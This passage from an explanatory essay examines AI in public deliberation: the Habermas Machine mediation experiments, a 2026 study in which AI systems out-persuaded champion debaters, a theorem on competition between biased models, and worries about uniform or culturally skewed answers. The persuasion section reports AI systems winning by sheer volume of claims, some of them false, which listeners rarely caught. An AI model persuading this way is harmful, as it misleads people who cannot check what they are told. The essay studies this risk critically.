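A chatbot can also try to help opponents find terms that they both accept. The best-known attempt is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that public decisions gain legitimacy from free discussion among equals. It works in five steps:

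1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system holds a simulated election with those predicted rankings to find the best drafts.
5. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a revised one.

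More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and independent judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and fairer. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements did not simply repeat the majority's view, and they gave the minority's criticisms more weight than its share of the group. The team got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people.

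The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional mediator. The machine also can't check facts. And people may endorse the same statement because it is vague. Both sides of the dispute over an official church could accept that "the state should respect the nation's religious heritage and the freedom of every citizen" and still disagree about whether the church should keep its status.

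Other critics object that participants send their opinions to a computer and never talk to one another. Melanie Garson, a conflict resolution specialist at University College London, worried that this gives them no chance to explain their feelings and develop empathy. She also noted that a minority could be too small to influence a statement but still suffer most from the resulting policy. In 2025 Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud argued that such tools can help people discover possible agreements but should not make binding decisions.

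Related experiments have had mixed results. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired Americans who disagreed about gun control for online conversations, and gave some of them an AI assistant that suggested more polite or understanding ways to phrase their messages. The partners of people who had the assistant found the conversations better and became more willing to respect the other side's right to its view, but positions on gun control changed little. This resembles the result in Omagh, where parents came to trust the other community without giving up their beliefs. But in a German survey experiment with 1,850 people, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a discussion if an AI system was going to run it.

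### Chatbots that out-argue champions

The fluency that helps a chatbot mediate also helps it persuade. In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, from Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, and rated it again.

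Ordinary people moved their partners 4.7 points towards the proposal, compared with a control group that chatted about something else. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved theirs 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved theirs 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did. The debaters had chosen the proposals, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI system that had beaten them, they still lost. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

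The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to the length and speed of human replies, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. When more of the claims were false, people were barely more likely to suspect their partner of making things up.

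This casts the most doubt on the assumption that listeners can judge what they hear, one of the conditions for a working marketplace of ideas. If people respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are true, whoever makes the most claims has an advantage, whether or not those claims are true.

There are reasons not to exaggerate the danger. Participants heard from one persuader at a time, so the study didn't test what happens when both sides have an AI advocate and can correct each other. Participants were also paid to keep reading. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The proposals were also about policy, where new information can reasonably change a person's mind. The AI systems made about 37 claims in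 an average conversation, but such claims might have less effect on someone who supports an official church because they believe God commands it.

Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich campaigns might get better systems than poor ones. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that supply the systems could decide which positions their models will argue for. This makes the paired requests in Anthropic's test more important, because they can show whether a model argues harder for one side. Cheap persuasion could also help small groups, such as a minority church that can't afford lobbyists.

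### Competition between models and the risk of uniform answers

If no company can build a neutral model, competition between biased ones might serve users instead. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that it can under certain conditions. In their main example, a doctor consults AI models from rival drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose drug 2 is better for a certain patient, and that a sale is worth 3 to the company that makes the drug:

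| | Doctor prescribes drug 1 | Doctor prescribes drug 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 6 | 8 |
| Value to company 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Value to company 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Average of the two companies | 7.5 | 9.5 |

Company 1 would prefer that the doctor choose the worse drug. But the companies' average payoff is always 1.5 more than the patient's benefit, so their biases cancel out. If the doctor is about to prescribe drug 1, company 2 gains 5 by having its model tell her the truth, while company 1 loses only 1.

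The general condition is that the user's goal must be close to a weighted average of the companies' goals, give or take a constant:

*u* ≈ *w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c*

Here *u* is the value of an outcome to the user, each *U* is its value to one company, the weights *w* are not negative, and *c* is the constant. Mathematicians say that such a goal lies in the "convex hull" of the others.

The proof extends the reasoning about the two drugs. If the models leave the user worse off than full information would, the companies must also be worse off on a weighted average. At least one of them would then gain by telling her everything, so the situation isn't stable. The proof holds whenever a single perfectly aligned model could have shown her the best choice. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for a user who makes some mistakes. They also prove one for a user who tests all the models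 and then relies on whichever serves her best, and this result needs no further assumption about how information is distributed.

To test whether the condition is realistic, they compared models' answers to opinion surveys with real people's answers. A weighted mix of models often matched a person much better than any single model did. This shows only that a suitable mix exists, not that companies will compete as the theorem requires.

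The theorem applies to a user making a choice with her own goals. It doesn't help people with different goals make a common decision or give them a reason to change those goals. It also fails if all the models lean the same way. If both companies in the example earned more from any drug than from advising rest, no weighted average would remove their shared bias towards prescribing. Models may share a political bias in the same way, since four of the five in Stray and colleagues' study leaned liberal. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies often give very similar answers even to open-ended requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, for example, most of them chose a river or a weaver.

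Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, think the problem goes beyond political leanings. Models learn mainly from internet text, where English-speaking and Western writers dominate, so the majority's assumptions become the default, from which every other way of thinking deviates. A religious school can choose its library books, but it can't afford to train its own large model. If it uses a commercial model to plan lessons, it may import secular habits of reasoning. Models also perform better in some languages than in others. In one comparison they cite, the best model answered 81 per cent of questions correctly in English and 57 per cent in Yoruba.

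Stray and colleagues worry about the opposite outcome, in which hostile groups each trust only their own AI system. They would prefer a few models that people on all sides trust. The two worries conflict, because a widely trusted model reduces fragmentation but leaves everyone who relies on it with the same blind spots.

Abiri and Towfigh conclude that the law must regulate how companies build models, because later adjustments change a model's answers but not its underlying knowledge. They probably overstate how hard it is to change a model after it is built. With only a short instruction, GPT-5.4 produced answers that both sides of most American disputes found fair. A small church can also adapt a free model to its own texts for a tiny fraction of the cost of training one. Abiri and Towfigh could answer that the adapted model would quote the church's scripture, but its reasoning would still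 reflect the internet text it was trained on. The church could check this by asking its members whether the model's answers represent what they believe.
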